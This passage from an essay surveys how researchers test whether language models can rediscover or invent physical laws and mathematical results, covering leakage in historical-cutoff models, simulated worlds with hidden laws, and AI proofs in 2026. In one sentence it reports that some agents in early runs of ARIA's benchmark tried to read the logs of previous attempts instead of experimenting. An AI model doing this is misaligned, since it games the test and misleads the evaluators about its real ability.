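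Contradiction training is also very similar to the test. For example, the card describes the model reasoning about the photoelectric effect. A better comparison would be to train one copy on contradictions that scientists had resolved before 1900, such as the orbit of Uranus, and a second copy on routine calculations from the same books. If the first copy then did better on the elevator and the photoelectric effect, skill at resolving small anomalies would have carried over to large ones.

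The judge learned from modern text, so its scores can also carry modern physics into the model, even if the pretraining text contains none. If the judge scores answers that divide light into pieces higher than answers about waves, a few hundred rounds of updates could teach the model to talk about pieces regardless of the evidence in the prompt.

### Keeping later knowledge out

Leakage can begin earlier, in the training text. The physics collection behind one line of Hla's models runs up to 1905, according to the card for *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, which lists v6 and v11 among its descendants. Max Planck proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation in fixed amounts, so those extra years matter for a model meant to rediscover the quantum. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* states that the standard base model includes some later text. Hla also trained a separate,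 strictly pre-1900 line, and comparing the two lines on the same problems would show how much the later texts help.

Larger models of this kind exist. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces Polish models trained on text from before 1918, also describes several others.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | Up to 1.2 billion | London English from 1800 onwards | 1875 |
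| GPT-1900 (Machina Mirabilis) | 3.3 billion | 22 billion tokens | 1900, with some later text |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens | Before 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | 1913 to 1946, depending on version |
| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | End of 1930 |

TypewriterLM and the earliest Ranke model have the training cutoffs closest to Hassabis's date. However, TypewriterLM's training text is in English, and Einstein published his early relativity papers in German. A model with the right cutoff may therefore still lack some of the knowledge Hassabis wants it to start from.

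talkie-1930 is too late for relativity. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, suggest testing such models on later advances, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers or the 1942 patent for xerography. They filtered their collection with a program that looks for anachronistic phrases, but some later knowledge got through. Library dates can be wrong, and a genuine old book may carry a modern introduction or footnotes.

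An earlier version with 7 billion parameters could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name some of his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter model can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

The smaller model's answer about Roosevelt was partly wrong, dating the Agricultural Adjustment Act to 1935 instead of 1933. Near misses in physics need caution for the same reason, because a small amount of leaked knowledge can produce a half-right answer. If a model says that light comes in separate pulses, it could have reasoned its way to part of the insight, or it could be reproducing traces of text printed after 1900.

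Direct tests for leakage can miss a lot. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), the paper on TypewriterLM, tests models on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Correct answers about events after the cutoff point to leakage, but a model with a poor memory can give wrong answers even about events that leaked. Suppose a model recalls 20% of the events it has read about, and a tenth of all later events leaked into its training text. It would answer only 2% of questions about later events correctly, which is easy to mistake for lucky guessing. The paper therefore warns that a good result cannot rule out leakage. Even a tiny leak matters for a physics test. A single textbook of 150,000 tokens would make up less than a thousandth of one percent of Hla's 22 billion.

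Post-training can add modern habits too. Levine and colleagues built their first practice examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge how well talkie followed instructions. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in listicles. Hla's judge could plausibly pass on a preference for explanations that involve quanta in the same way.

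Telling a current model to ignore everything after 1911 is much easier than training a new one, but *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge. The instructions are least effective when that knowledge bears on the question only indirectly. A model might avoid mentioning Einstein but still focus on the equality of inertial and gravitational mass because modern books emphasize it.

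### A finer measure than pass or fail

Levine and colleagues have a way to measure how far later events surprise a model. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and calculated how many bits per byte of text the model would need to encode them:

$$\text{surprise} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{t} \log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $B$ is the length of the description in bytes and $x_t$ is its $t$-th token. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

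The same measure could detect partial progress towards a theory. After a description of the evidence, researchers could present the correct postulate or one of several false ones, all in equally natural period language, and compare the model's surprise at each. If two 100-byte postulates have surprises of 1.0 and 1.2 bits per byte, the model gives the first a probability $2^{20}$, or about a million, times higher. A model might assign a higher probability to the correct postulate long before it generated one itself. Repeating the measurement without the evidence would show whether the difference came from the evidence or already existed because of leakage or wording.

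talkie's makers also tested how far it could go beyond its reading by asking it to write computer programs, which nobody did in 1930. They showed it a few examples of the programming language Python and gave it 100 attempts per problem. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, the model saw a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The model probably had some grasp of reversing an operation, but the example supplied nearly everything else. Larger models in the series did slowly better.

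### Disguising a discovery instead of withholding it

Researchers can use a modern model if they hide which discovery they are asking about. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,214 machine-learning papers from ICLR 2025. One model rewrote each paper's abstract as a problem statement without the solution. Another proposed a solution and revised it using its own criticism and that of a second model. An earlier abstract by Mishra and colleagues describes turning landmark discoveries into puzzles that use none of the field's vocabulary, which is closer to Hassabis's proposal.

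A judge model rated the models' solutions feasible and complete for more than 70% of the conference problems, but the solutions strictly matched the published approach less than 19% of the time. Mishra and colleagues take the low match rate as a sign of real problem-solving, because a model that had memorised the papers would match them more often. This is reasonable evidence that the models weren't recalling the particular paper, but they may have recalled other standard methods, since most machine-learning problems have several plausible approaches.

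Twenty researchers also compared the models' proposals with published solutions to problems from the following year's conference, without knowing which was which. Excluding ties, they preferred the models' proposals 73.5% of the time on how well they solved the problem and 65.2% of the time on originality, with no clear difference in feasibility. But nobody carried out the proposals, and in the study by Si and colleagues, models' ideas lost their lead once people carried them out. The models had also revised their answers to fit the exact problem statement shown to the researchers, which the human authors had never seen.

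Success was much rarer when a solution required an analogy with another field. This is a limit within combinational creativity, similar to the weakness at blending that Schapiro and colleagues found. This limit matters for rediscovery because major theories often join areas that people had treated separately.

A famous discovery is harder to hide from a model than a conference paper. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a 20-billion-parameter model five scientific disputes and asked which of two candidates reinterpreted the existing theory. In one dispute, the candidates were relativity and Lorentz's ether. In another, they were two explanations for why distant exploding stars looked too faint, either that dark energy was speeding up the expansion of the universe or that grey dust was blocking their light. Each dispute had a named version, which kept the real terms,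 and a disguised version, which replaced every term with a meaningless label. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Dispute | Named | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned ordinary crystals | 100% | 50% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% |
| Two constructed controls | 83% | 25% |
| All five | 87% | 48% |

The model still identified relativity in the disguised trials because the factor $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}$ is recognisable whatever the variables are called. The discovery that people most want to use as a test is therefore among the hardest to disguise. Excluding relativity, the model was right in about 17 of the 48 disguised trials.

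Remembering history may not fully explain why the model's accuracy fell when the names were removed. Its accuracy also fell sharply on the constructed controls, which were not historical episodes, so the model could hardly have read how they turned out. Ordinary words probably help a model reason as well as remember. A person would also struggle to see why "quantity A" might matter to "process B". A disguise can therefore hide too little to stop recall or so much that it prevents reasoning, and we can't tell from a low score which has happened.

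### Many small discoveries after the cutoff

Testing whether a model can rediscover one famous theory gives researchers only one success or failure. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) tested models on many small results dated after their knowledge cutoffs. In materials science, a model had to produce the chemical formula of a material with given properties. In genomics, it had to propose changes to a DNA sequence that would produce a given pattern of activity. An answer counted only if it matched the later result exactly.

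The study varied how many facts appeared exactly once in the training data. More of these one-off facts consistently led to more discoveries. The explanation comes from how statisticians estimate the number of species a survey has missed. If many species appear only once in the sample, the survey probably missed many others. Similarly, a model trained on many one-off facts learns to give more probability to statements it has never read, which include every discovery.

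Most unread statements are false, however, so the same habit produces errors. If $\gamma$ is the average chance that one of the model's plausible new statements is true, then

$$\frac{\text{discoveries}}{\text{plausible errors}} = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0.5$, the model makes one error for each discovery, and at $\gamma = 0.01$ it makes 99. Uzunoglu and colleagues associate high values with incremental science and low ones with ambitious science. On this account, a model that makes bold claims should mostly be wrong, so Machina Mirabilis's many failures do not by themselves count against its few near misses. They do mean that someone has to find the good answer among the bad ones.

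The effect could carry over from one science to another, but only when the training also included data from the field being tested. This fits Zhang, Neubig and Yue's earlier finding that reinforcement learning needs some relevant knowledge to build on. Finding a formula for a specified material is exploratory work, though, so the result doesn't show whether such training would help with tasks that require changing the rules.

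### What a rediscovery test hands the model

The argument from rediscovery to new theory is that a model that can find general relativity from the knowledge of 1911 also has the ability to find a theory that nobody has yet. The weak point in this argument is that the test itself gives the model help.

| Part of the work | In a rediscovery test | For a new theory |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | The testers name the puzzle | Someone must decide which puzzle is worth years of work |
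| Choosing the facts | The prompt contains the relevant ones | They lie among irrelevant and mistaken ones, or nobody has measured them |
| Knowing that an answer exists | History guarantees it | The puzzle may be an error, or insoluble with present knowledge |
| Recognising the answer | A judge compares it with the known theory | The evidence may take years to arrive |

Choosing the facts can be a large part of the discovery. If the answer depends on three facts out of 1,000, there are about 166 million possible sets of three. A physicist would need judgement to narrow these down, but a model doesn't if its prompt lists the right three. The Einstein Test gives the model less of this help because it supplies a whole library, though its testers still name the puzzle. Hla's prompts gave the model much more help.

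Planck's work illustrates how a scientist chooses a question. As 张 recounts, his formula for the radiation of hot bodies fitted the experiments quite well. He could have treated what still bothered him as a minor flaw, but he kept asking about it and arrived at energy quanta. A test that starts by describing the problem to a model doesn't measure whether the model would have decided that the problem needed explaining.

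A judge who knows the answer changes the task even more, because they can pick the one promising answer out of a hundred, which no one could do for an unsolved problem like dark matter. In 1984, Dan Shechtman reported a crystal whose pattern broke the accepted rules of crystallography. Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes, argued that it was only several ordinary crystals grown together. A panel led by Pauling would have rejected Shechtman's answer, but today's judges would recognize it as correct because they know about quasicrystals.

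How much a pass should count therefore depends on how often a model without the needed ability would pass anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 50% chance that language models can produce major new theories. If they can, a strong model passes the test 60% of the time. If they can't, hints and leakage still let it pass 20% of the time. A pass should then raise that estimate to 75%. If better controls cut the undeserved passes to 5%, a pass should raise it to 92%. This example shows why removing hints is as valuable as improving the model.

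Researchers could also test the effect of hints by running the general relativity test four times: first with only the 1911 library, then with a request to explain gravity, then with the equality of inertial and gravitational mass pointed out, and finally with Einstein's elevator thought experiment. Zahavy would expect a strong model to succeed only once it has Einstein's assumptions. A model that succeeded from the library alone would refute his claim that such models are structurally incapable of making the jump to those assumptions. As with open problems, researchers would have to compare copies of the model with different training to learn how it got the ability.

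### Why failure by a small model proves little

The same reasoning applies to Machina Mirabilis. Even if language models can in principle produce new theories, one this small might pass only 2% of the time, compared with 0.5% if they cannot. Its failure should lower the 50% estimate to 49.6%. With the numbers used earlier, failure by a strong model would lower it to 33%.

Besides being small, Hla's model has two other serious handicaps. It can handle only 2,048 tokens at once, or roughly 1,500 words, including the question and answer, and it was trained on limited text. By the usual estimate of training computation, six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, talkie took about 47 times as much computation to train as Hla's model. Even talkie suffers from badly scanned books. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only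 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Equations are probably transcribed less accurately than prose.

talkie has a useful control that Hla's project could copy. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of computation, but on text from the web. talkie did about as well on language and numbers and worse on knowledge, although removing questions that make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap. In a rediscovery test, a twin that has read about relativity shows what a model of that size can do with the theory. If the twin can't explain the photoelectric effect correctly either, the old-text model's failure says nothing about creativity.

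Current models are much more capable. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a set of research problems that physicists had solved but never published, each of which would take a top physicist about a day. In September 2026, leading models solved about 60% of them. When the set was complete, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90%. The physicists had chosen the questions and knew that each had an answer, so these results are evidence about solving problems rather than finding them. But they show that the muddled reasoning of a model with 3.3 billion parameters is not typical of language models.

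The strongest models have read about relativity, and the models that haven't are weak. More old text would help, but the supply is limited. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022, and a 1911 cutoff would leave less. Reinforcement learning on mathematics could strengthen such a model without teaching it any modern physics. Alternatively, researchers could test a strong model on unfamiliar physics, for example by simulating planets that obey a law nobody has written about.

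## Invented worlds with hidden laws

A researcher can test a model's ability to discover physical laws by writing a new one into a simulator. No text contains the new law, so even a model trained on every physics book must work it out from observations, and the researcher doesn't need to keep discoveries such as relativity out of the training data. The researcher also knows the right answer and can choose how far the law departs from familiar physics.

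*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) uses simple rooms as its invented worlds. One room is a control with ordinary mechanics, three movable balls and a decorative grey tile. Each of the 14 other rooms changes one physical law. The control matters because a model that reports a strange law there would probably report one anywhere.

Success in an invented world can mean three different achievements. The planet Mars provides an example of each.

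| Achievement | What the system receives | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting | Past positions of Mars in the sky | Its next positions |
| Finding an equation in given variables | Masses, distances and forces | The formula that connects them |
| Inventing the variables | Positions of Mars and the sun in the sky | New quantities, such as angles around the sun, that make the motion simple |

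Finding an equation roughly matches category B in Shalyt and colleagues' scheme. Inventing variables is closer to category C (new frameworks) and to changing the rules of a field.

### Good orbits, wrong forces

Kepler could predict the planets' positions before Newton explained their motion. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law of gravity. 张 dates the experiment to July 2026, but the paper appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2025.

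The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. The model had 109 million parameters and was given only positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

The network didn't output forces, so extracting its law of gravity took three steps:

1. They trained it further to predict the strength of the gravitational force on a planet, using 10,000 solar systems.
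2. They collected its force predictions for a fresh sample of solar systems.
3. They ran a symbolic regression, which searches through possible formulas for one that reproduces the predicted forces from the two masses and the distance $r$.

The correct formula is $F \propto m_1 m_2 / r^2$. Five samples, each containing many solar systems, gave five different formulas, all wrong. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include distance. Another was $F \propto \sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$. The same procedure found Newton's law every time when it was repeated with a comparison model that received the true masses, velocities and relative positions.

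The disagreement among the five formulas mainly suggests that the network had no consistent law. A formula search returns a formula even when the predictions follow no rule, so the five formulas are probably not separate theories stored in the network.

The test also asked for something that the positions barely reveal. If $M$ is the sun's mass and $m$ the much smaller mass of the planet, the planet's acceleration is

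$$a = \frac{F}{m} = \frac{GM}{r^2}$$

The planet's mass cancels out of the equation for its motion, so a heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same orbit, but the force on the heavy one is larger. Unlike the network, the comparison model had the masses, so asking for acceleration would have been fairer. Still, three of the five formulas leave out distance, which can be calculated from the positions, so the missing masses can't explain the whole failure.

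In another experiment, they took networks trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello and trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructions were often wrong, but they usually allowed the same next moves as the true board. This suggests that the networks had learned enough about the board to predict legal moves, and that their original training did little to reward learning more.

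This is good evidence that a model can predict accurately without learning a general law. It is weaker evidence about current language models, which can propose equations, run experiments and check the equations against the results. Vafa and colleagues note that another group's network did recover Newton's law of gravity once its design included his laws of motion.

### Altered laws with known variables

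In *NewtonBench*, Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) asked language models for the equation itself. They started from 12 known laws and changed operators or exponents. For example, a change to Newton's law of gravity could make the force fall with the cube of the distance instead of the square. Easy laws have one or two changes, and the medium and hard levels each add one or two more to the level before.

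The model experiments by choosing inputs, such as two masses and a distance, and receives the simulator's output. In the simplest setting, the output comes directly from the hidden law. In the other two, the law is one part of a larger system, and the model is given the system's other equations and must use them to isolate the law's effect. With 108 altered laws and three settings, the benchmark has 324 tasks. An answer counts as correct if its formula has the right structure, whatever the values of its constants.

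Yu, Feng and colleagues ran newer models on the benchmark in November 2026 (*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*). The last three rows show these models' results without the extra tools the researchers were developing.

| Model | Easy law alone | Hard law alone | Easy law, complex system | Hard law, complex system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.3% | 87.5% | 72.9% | 40.3% |
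| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 69.4% | 62.5% | 16.7% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 94.4% | 56.9% | 76.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 78.7% | 25.0% | 41.7% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.1% | 44.4% | 38.0% | 3.7% |

The newer models are small or fast ones, so their scores don't show how well the strongest current models would do.

Some of the failures came from careless handling of evidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made claims that its own data did not support in about a quarter of its attempts, and in about 16% it kept a hypothesis after recognising that the evidence conflicted with it. Yu and colleagues gave the models a system that records each hypothesis, tests it against all the data so far and prompts the model to reconsider. This raised Flash-Lite's score on the hardest tasks from 3.7% to 11.1% without further training.

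Access to a code interpreter helped weak models but hurt some stronger ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash's overall score fell from 50.6% to 40.9%. Zheng and colleagues think the stronger models began fitting formulas too early and stopped at one that was good enough.

As *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out, NewtonBench tells the model which variables matter. It therefore tests the second achievement but not the third.

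Finding the right equation is also different from fitting the data well. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) gives two examples from GPT-5.5. For rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, the model's formula fitted the data better than the reference but captured only the trend. For the bending of light in glass, it recovered the complete hidden law but fitted worse than the reference. A benchmark that scored only fit would have wrongly ranked the first answer above the second.

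### Worlds with several unknown rules

ARIA, a British research funding agency, built a system called Albert to test whether language models could discover rules that don't hold in any real science. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (5 June 2026) describes five virtual worlds for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world has about five rules and three to six instruments.

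Albert divides the work among several copies of a language model. One explores, one proposes hypotheses and experiments, one chooses what to test, and one runs the test. The cycle repeats until Albert submits a theory or 24 hours pass.

GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, genetics or physics, and there were some rules in those worlds that no model found. Scores had risen considerably over the previous six months.

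ARIA's scoring is generous because it counts the best of three runs and doesn't penalise wrong rules. If a model had an independent 50% chance of finding each of five rules, it would find 2.5 per run on average, but its best run of three would average 3.4. Listing extra guesses could raise the score further.

ARIA keeps the rules secret so that they don't end up in training data. As a result, outsiders can't tell whether the rules that agents missed required a new concept or just more careful experiments. ARIA also had to isolate the runs from one another, because some agents in early runs tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead of experimenting.

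In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built 22 worlds of moving particles, with features such as forces that reverse over time, invisible particles and extra dimensions. To pass, a model had to predict new trajectories accurately and explain the world's physics well enough, as graded by another model using a human-written marking guide. The strongest of 11 models passed about half the worlds. The models consistently failed where they had to uncover something hidden, such as an extra dimension or an unseen kind of particle. The model that predicted most accurately did not give the best explanations.

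Hidden particles are like the unseen planet that explained Uranus's orbit, so even these failures concern exploration more than transformation. The instructions also warn that the laws may differ from those of our universe. Einstein had no such warning about Newton's laws in 1905, and part of his achievement was to suspect them. Researchers could test for that suspicion by omitting the warning and mixing altered worlds with ordinary ones.

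### Who chooses the variables?

*Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) leaves more of the choice to the model. In one of its worlds, the model can count two animal populations and adjust a food supply. The instructions don't mention two hidden resources, each of which feeds one population and is used up by the other. The model has to decide how many hidden quantities to include and how they interact.

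The model runs experiments within a limited budget and writes its theory as a short program. Separate software then estimates the program's numerical constants, so a model can't fail just because it calculates badly. In most worlds, the theory must predict how the system behaves under conditions outside the usual range, after interventions, and over much longer runs, with errors below a tenth of the system's variation.

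GPT 6 Astra solved 48 of 80 worlds and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. The other seven models solved between 17 and 24. Even when the models failed, they had usually collected enough data. In 55% of the failed attempts, the true equations passed the tests when the software started from random constants and fitted them to the data from the model's experiments. In another 37%, the equations passed when the software started from the correct constants.

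Models did worse on worlds with hidden quantities, but mostly for other reasons, mainly the difficulty of working out the equations. Among worlds that change over time, excluding the network worlds, models solved 71% of those without hidden quantities and 23% of those with at least one. To test whether the hidden quantities caused this gap, Ji and colleagues gave four models 18 of the harder worlds again with every hidden quantity displayed. Successes rose only from 8 to 17 out of 72, whereas the same models had solved 45 of 60 on worlds without hidden quantities.

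This result counts against a simple ladder on which inventing variables is a higher and harder step than finding an equation. But Unsatz makes the variables unusually easy to find, because the model can pay to read the exact value of a hidden quantity. If it asks for one that doesn't exist, it gets nothing back, so it can learn how many there are. In real science, nobody can request a measurement of a quantity that no one has thought of yet. The programming language given to the model can also always express the true theory, so no world requires a new kind of mathematics.

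### Machines that build their own concepts

Some specialised systems do construct variables that nobody gave them. Li, Gu and Wu (2024), in *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning*, trained a neural network on the directions of the sun and Mars as seen from a simulated Earth. The network had to compress these directions into a few numbers $h$, learn an equation for how the numbers change,

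$$\frac{dh}{dt} = f(h)$$

and then use them to reconstruct the sky at later times.

They tried between one and four numbers. Two worked much better than one, and a third and fourth helped only slightly, so they kept two. Both numbers were combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars around the sun, and each changed at a constant rate. This is simpler than the motion seen from Earth, where Mars sometimes appears to move backwards.

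The network had a lot of help. The simulated planets moved in perfect circles, and people chose the measurements and recognised what the two numbers meant. One of the angles was also practically in the data already, since the direction from Earth to the sun is the reverse of the direction from the sun to Earth. And the network had no earlier theory to give up, as Copernicus did.

Even so, limiting the network to a few numbers seems to have helped it find simple variables. The orbit network of Vafa and colleagues had no such limit, which may be one reason it predicted well without learning a consistent law. But the two networks differ in many other ways, so testing this would require training the same network with and without the limit.

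*AI-Newton* (2025) describes a system that builds new concepts from earlier ones. From simulated experiments with balls and springs, it formed an average of about 90 physical concepts and 50 general laws, including Newton's second law. It had to construct even the concept of velocity. It first found that colliding balls conserve kinetic energy, then extended this into a full law of energy conservation.

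These systems reach the third achievement on a small scale, though physicists already knew the concepts they arrived at. They show that a machine can invent useful variables without anything like human intuition. But neither is a general language model, so they don't show whether a language model rewarded for other creative work would learn to do the same.

### Does practice in simple worlds help in complex ones?

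GPT-5's fall from 90% to 40% on NewtonBench could reflect a missing ability or the same ability applied to harder tasks. The pattern of scores doesn't show which. A hard law alone lowers GPT-5's score only slightly, and a complex system alone lowers it somewhat more. If these two effects added up on the log-odds scale, GPT-5 would solve about 67% of tasks that combine them, well above the actual 40%. A missing ability could explain the gap, but so could ordinary errors that make each other worse. For example, a model that misjudges another part of the system will look for the hidden law in the wrong numbers.

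Complexity can also strain a model's memory more than its ability to find laws. In *Openhagen Worlds*, Lorup (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol on harder versions of several discovery problems. When he added hidden structure to a single question, the model solved at least seven of eight problems. On three long projects with 13 to 20 linked stages, it solved at most two of eight. Older readings disappeared from view as a project went on, and the model often failed to write down what it would need later. However, the questions with added structure stated what type of law to look for, so the model's success on them doesn't show that it could devise a new type.

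Lorup's study also comes closest to the test that would distinguish the two views, which is to train a model on simple worlds and test it on complex ones. He had a 9-billion-parameter model attempt problems from many kinds of world, then trained it on its successful attempts and some from stronger models. Its success rate on new problems from 12 of the trained kinds rose from 9.0% to 14.8%, partly because it learned to format answers correctly. On three kinds it had not trained on, the rate rose from 8.3% to 16.7%, with all the gain coming from two of them.

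In the rule induction worlds, the model proposes sets of three numbers, is told whether each fits a hidden rule, and then states the rule. By the last round of training, it solved three quarters of the easiest problems but still none of the standard ones. This is consistent with a ladder of separate abilities, but the standard problems may have been too hard for a model of this size. Lorup also trained on many levels and kinds of world together, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of practice on the easy problems.

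Lorup found a clearer limit on transfer between two kinds of laboratory task. Training a model with reinforcement learning to check whether an experiment replicates raised its success on new replication problems from 22.1% to 72.1%, but its success at comparing two measuring methods went from 14.1% to 12.5%. When a third of the practice problems involved comparing methods, the model improved at both tasks, to 58.3% on replication and 32.8% on comparison. Each skill was trainable but seemed to need its own practice. However, the two tasks are not different levels of creativity, and each result comes from a single training run.

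Ji and colleagues tested another kind of transfer, reusing a discovery without further training. Models that started with a correct program for one world solved a related world in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for models without one. The advantage nearly vanished in a control world that lacked the shared mechanism. One discovery can evidently help with the next, but both views allow a particular idea to transfer in this way.

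Unsatz could support a proper test because its software can generate any number of new worlds. Suppose a model starts with the average success rates of 71% on worlds without hidden quantities and 23% on worlds with them. Researchers could train it only on the first kind until it solves 90%. If one ability determines both scores, the same shift in log-odds should raise the second score to about 52%. A much smaller rise would favour the ladder view, provided that a second copy trained on worlds with hidden quantities did improve at them. Researchers could then display the hidden quantities in some test worlds to see whether the first copy was failing to find the variables or failing to write their equations.

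## What AI systems have discovered in mathematics and physics

In an invented world, the researcher already knows the law that the model has to find. During 2026, AI systems also settled real questions whose answers nobody knew, including some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The kind of novelty each result shows is often hard to identify. A clever combination of known ideas can solve a very hard problem without giving much evidence that the system can change the rules of a field.

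### More pairs than Erdős thought possible

Take $n$ dots on a flat surface and count the pairs that lie exactly one unit apart. Nine dots in a three-by-three grid make 12 such pairs. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how high the count can go. According to Physics World, he thought the limit was

$$n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$$

where $C$ is a positive constant.

Erdős's own best arrangement was a grid with carefully chosen spacing. The squared distance between two dots in a grid has the form $a^2 + b^2$, and some numbers can be written in this form in more than one way. For example, $65 = 1^2 + 8^2 = 4^2 + 7^2$. Allowing for order and direction, 16 different steps from a dot cover a distance of $\sqrt{65}$. Shrinking the grid until $\sqrt{65}$ becomes one unit gives every dot far enough from the edge 16 partners instead of four. Using 1,105 instead of 65 gives 32. Larger grids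 allow numbers that give each dot more partners, but the count grows slowly.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing an infinite family of arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number. Because $C/\log\log n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, any fixed $\delta$ eventually exceeds it, but $n$ may have to be very large. ScienceAlert reports that the best version so far, by the mathematician Will Sawin, starts to beat the grid at around $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$ dots, where $\log\log n$ is only about 15.

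The square grid works because $a^2 + b^2$ equals $(a+bi)(a-bi)$, where $i$ is the square root of −1, so choosing a good distance is a question about factoring in a particular number system. Gradient Flow's *An AI Math Breakthrough and the New Division of Labor* describes the model's key idea as finding a number system that contains many hidden equal distances and translating it back into dots. The model wrote the complete proof in a single pass. Nine mathematicians then checked and modestly simplified it.

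The result impressed mathematicians, but they disagreed about its originality. Arul Shankar, a number theorist whom OpenAI quoted, said it showed that models can have original and ingenious ideas. Timothy Gowers wrote that no earlier AI-generated proof had come close to the standard of a top journal, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Thomas Bloom was also very surprised, but less so after he learned how the construction worked. Aschieri's *Mechanical Intelligence and Creative Intelligence* quotes him calling the construction a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalisation of Erdős's own grid. Aschieri concludes that the model combined existing techniques without creating fundamentally new concepts, and Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* likewise describes the result as a clever use of existing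 ideas. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan thinks the work drew on existing ideas but also introduced small new abstractions.

Bloom's point seems to rule out calling the result transformational. Erdős's grid already applied number theory to the problem, so the model didn't have to discover that connection. It generalized the grid and found a much better case. This is combination and exploration at a very high level, and it goes well beyond what Mishra and colleagues saw in older models, which seldom solved problems that needed an analogy with another field.

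Mullainathan's reading still matters for the ladder view because, if abstractions come in all sizes, developing a new theory might require a larger abstraction, or several, rather than a separate ability. But a small abstraction inside one proof may have little in common with a new concept of time.

### Counterexamples and constructions

An AI system also found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, the idea that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant. The determinant measures how much the map stretches areas near each point. For example, the map $(x, y) \to (x + y^2,\; y)$ has determinant 1 everywhere, and the polynomial map $(u, v) \to (u - v^2,\; v)$ undoes it. Finding a counterexample was very hard, but checking one is a routine matter of calculating the determinant and showing that two different points land in the same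 place.

In September, OpenAI released a proof that smooth solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can "blow up", meaning they stop being smooth within a finite time. This settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. De Toffoli and Duede write in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that it also started a heated dispute about how much of the work human mathematicians had done.

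On October 6, OpenAI published more than 700 AI-written papers that solve over 300 open problems. According to *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (Ren Pingsheng, 2026), Fields Medalist Hugo Duminil-Copin said the papers had almost flattened his area of research.

*OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) describes six papers from December 4 in which an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The model constructed exotic spheres, which can be matched point by point with the ordinary four-dimensional sphere without tearing, but only with creases.

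| Problem | What the AI system found | How people can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distances | Arrangements with more pairs than the conjecture allows | Reading the proof |
| Jacobian conjecture | A polynomial map without a polynomial inverse | Direct calculation |
| Navier–Stokes | A smooth flow that blows up | Running the formal proof |
| Four-dimensional spheres | Spaces that match the sphere continuously but not smoothly | Running the Lean proof of the main result |

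Each of the four results gives an object that has a surprising property and satisfies definitions mathematicians already had. In Wiggins's terms, $R$ stayed the same and the search went somewhere new. Bloom said he would have been more impressed by a proof of Erdős's conjecture than by a counterexample, presumably because a proof has to cover every possible arrangement, while a counterexample needs only one successful construction.

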